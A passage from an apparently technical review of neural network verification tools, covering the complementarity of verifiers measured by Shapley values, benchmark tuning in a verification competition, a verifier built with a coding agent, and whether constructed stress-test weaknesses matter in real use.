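This measure can undervalue verifiers that solve the same instances. Suppose verifiers A and B both solve instances 1 to 8, and C solves 9 and 10. Removing only A or only B loses no answers, because the other solves the same instances. A and B therefore each have a marginal contribution of 0, while C's is 2, but removing both A and B would lose eight of the ten answers.

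The Shapley value, from game theory, corrects for this. It is the number of newly solved instances a verifier contributes when verifiers are added to the set one at a time, averaged over every possible order. For solve counts, this is the same as giving each solved instance one point and splitting it equally among the verifiers that solve it. A and B get 4 points each, and C gets 2.

König calculated both measures for five CPU verifiers on 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, at ε = 0.012:

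| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 |

BaBSB, an early branch-and-bound verifier, solved a fifth as many instances as VeriNet but solved more instances that no other tool could solve. The tool that solved the most instances overall ranks last by marginal contribution.

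König concludes that the verifiers strongly complement one another, but the effect looks smaller in absolute numbers for this group. VeriNet alone solved 94% of the 1,913 instances that at least one of the five tools solved. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each would have solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than running VeriNet alone for an hour. On the CIFAR-10 instances, splitting the hour between Neurify and VeriNet would have solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

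The gain can be larger in other settings. König repeated the MNIST experiment with nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04. Across these values, Marabou solved 784 instances that no other CPU tool solved. Its share of such instances rose steeply as ε increased, so an experiment at one small ε would have missed most of Marabou's contribution.

Some of the complementarity comes from software errors rather than differences in method. BaDNB solved 250 CIFAR-10 instances that neither α,β-CROWN nor a third GPU tool, MN-BaB, could solve, but both returned many undefined errors. Nearly all the answers on these networks were counterexamples, so the 250 instances also give little evidence that BaDNB is better at proofs.

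König found much less complementarity among the GPU tools in the results of the 2022 competition. α,β-CROWN was the only one of the three with a marginal contribution above zero in any category. König attributes the difference mainly to the variety of networks, since the competition used 17 image classifiers for local robustness and the study used 79. Competition teams also tune their tools for the benchmarks, which may have contributed.

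König added the CPU tools to the 2022 analysis. In the category for convolutional networks, Marabou solved 122 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 312, but Marabou solved 36 that no other entrant did, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN. A user who already had α,β-CROWN would have gained more from adding Marabou than from adding a tool that solved more instances but had similar strengths to the one they had.

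### Tuning to public benchmarks

Competition entrants know most of the benchmarks well before they submit. In the 2026 regular track, 15 of the 24 benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their name. Teams proposed the benchmarks between April and June and submitted their tools by mid-July.

Several teams describe how they adapt to particular benchmarks. The NNV team tailors its method to each one. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version of its program for the competition and advises people to use the main version for anything else. But NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning. If so, NeuralSAT may trail the leading tools partly because their developers prepared them for the benchmarks.

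Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that a person describes what they want and an AI system writes most of the code. Vibecheck combines interval and linear bounds, zonotopes, other set-based methods, mixed-integer programming, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, and a GPU-based branch-and-bound search. They describe only the branch-and-bound search as "maybe new".

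Vibecheck's second place shows that two people with a coding agent can now assemble a leading verifier quickly, largely from published ideas. The same group's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh, but it runs on CPUs and supports fewer networks. Vibecheck also avoided penalties on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, which is better evidence of soundness than avoiding them on ordinary benchmarks.

The result doesn't show how well Vibecheck would do on problems its developers had never seen. A coding agent can run a public benchmark, inspect the failures, change the program and try again many times a day. Each change may improve the program in general or only on the networks in that benchmark. Ladner and colleagues don't say how much of Vibecheck's development was done this way.

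Its scores did not obviously collapse on newer benchmarks. On the four regular-track benchmarks with 2026 in their names, it scored 100 on three and 86.8 on the fourth, Challenging Certified Training. On the four new benchmarks in the extended track, it scored 100 on two, 98.0 on another, and 76.0 on a variant of ACAS Xu. But these benchmarks were also public before the submission deadline, so they aren't a clean test.

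A better test would run the July version, unchanged, on networks published afterwards. VeriStress-GT could generate some of them, though a fair comparison would also need new trained networks. The test should include every leading tool, because human developers have been tuning α,β-CROWN and its rivals to the existing benchmarks for years. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers, and Stony Brook researchers proposed three of the regular-track benchmarks, but Vibecheck didn't beat α,β-CROWN on any of them.

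Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions have less tool tuning and include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. These aims conflict somewhat, because tracking progress requires fixed instances, which are the easiest to tune for. Keeping some networks secret until the tools are final would help, as long as the organisers could be sure the tools could load them.

### Does an artificial weakness matter in use?

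If a verifier times out on a constructed network with a short proof, the timeout shows that the verifier has a weakness, but not how often users will encounter it. Suppose a verifier fails on 80% of instances with a certain structure and on 5% of all others. If the structure appears in 1% of the instances that users care about, it accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the failures, while the others account for almost 5. Removing the weakness would then prevent fewer failures than halving the failure rate on the others. If the structure appears in 20% of instances, removing the weakness would prevent more. A stress test can measure the 80% failure rate, but not how common the structure is among the instances users care about.

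Ordinary benchmarks don't supply that number either. König wants a benchmark to be diverse and also representative, meaning that its difficulty matches that of real-world instances. To make the 79 networks representative, König took them from the verification literature and assumed that they resemble the networks researchers generally use to evaluate verifiers. They may, but researchers mostly use small digit and photograph classifiers, which may not resemble the networks used by companies or in aircraft. The same objection applies to most of the competition.

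Results on one kind of robustness benchmark can be a poor guide to results on another. On MEAP, the order from best to worst was PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou. On oval21, the order was reversed, so anyone who used MEAP to choose a verifier for oval21's networks would have chosen the worst of the four. On MNIST_fc, the order was the same as on MEAP except that Marabou finished ahead of NeuralSAT. Four tools are too few to establish a positive or negative relationship between the rankings.

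Troxell and colleagues defend stress tests as tools for development. They suggest that a developer could try a new branching rule on MEAP instances, or a tighter relaxation on input-corner instances. If a change meant to tighten the bounds makes no difference on instances where loose bounds are the main obstacle, the developer learns that early and with little effort. The instances can be rare and still be useful in this way, as long as the diagnosis of what makes them hard is right. For MEAP it may not be, because the bounds can fail at the minimum over pairs instead of at the pairs themselves. Constructed instances have also exposed real bugs, and a bug that produces a false UNSAT can affect any user whose network triggers it.

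A stronger reply is that useful properties can create the same structure. One part of NN4Sys concerns networks that estimate how many database records a query will return. A larger input should give a larger estimate, so the property compares the network's outputs at two related inputs. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the same network and bound the difference between them. If a neuron receives s + 0.1 in one copy and s − 0.1 in the other, the difference is

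ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1).

As in the paired-bias example, relaxing the two neurons separately gives a bound that is too low. Here the pair comes from checking whether the estimate rises with the input, and no benchmark designer added it to make the problem hard. Such cases may become more common because the competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that apply one network several times or compare different networks.

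Shmuel and Katz's joint constraints also helped Marabou solve many more ordinary robustness queries. Dependence between neurons therefore matters outside networks built to exploit it, although the gain doesn't show how often exact or nearly exact pairs are the cause.

To measure that directly, researchers could collect timeouts from networks in use, search each network for groups of neurons with nearly proportional weights, add the missing joint constraints and rerun the verifier. If many timeouts disappeared, the constructed instances would be good models of a practical problem. If few did, developers would have reason to work on other causes of failure, even if their tools still failed on the constructed instances.
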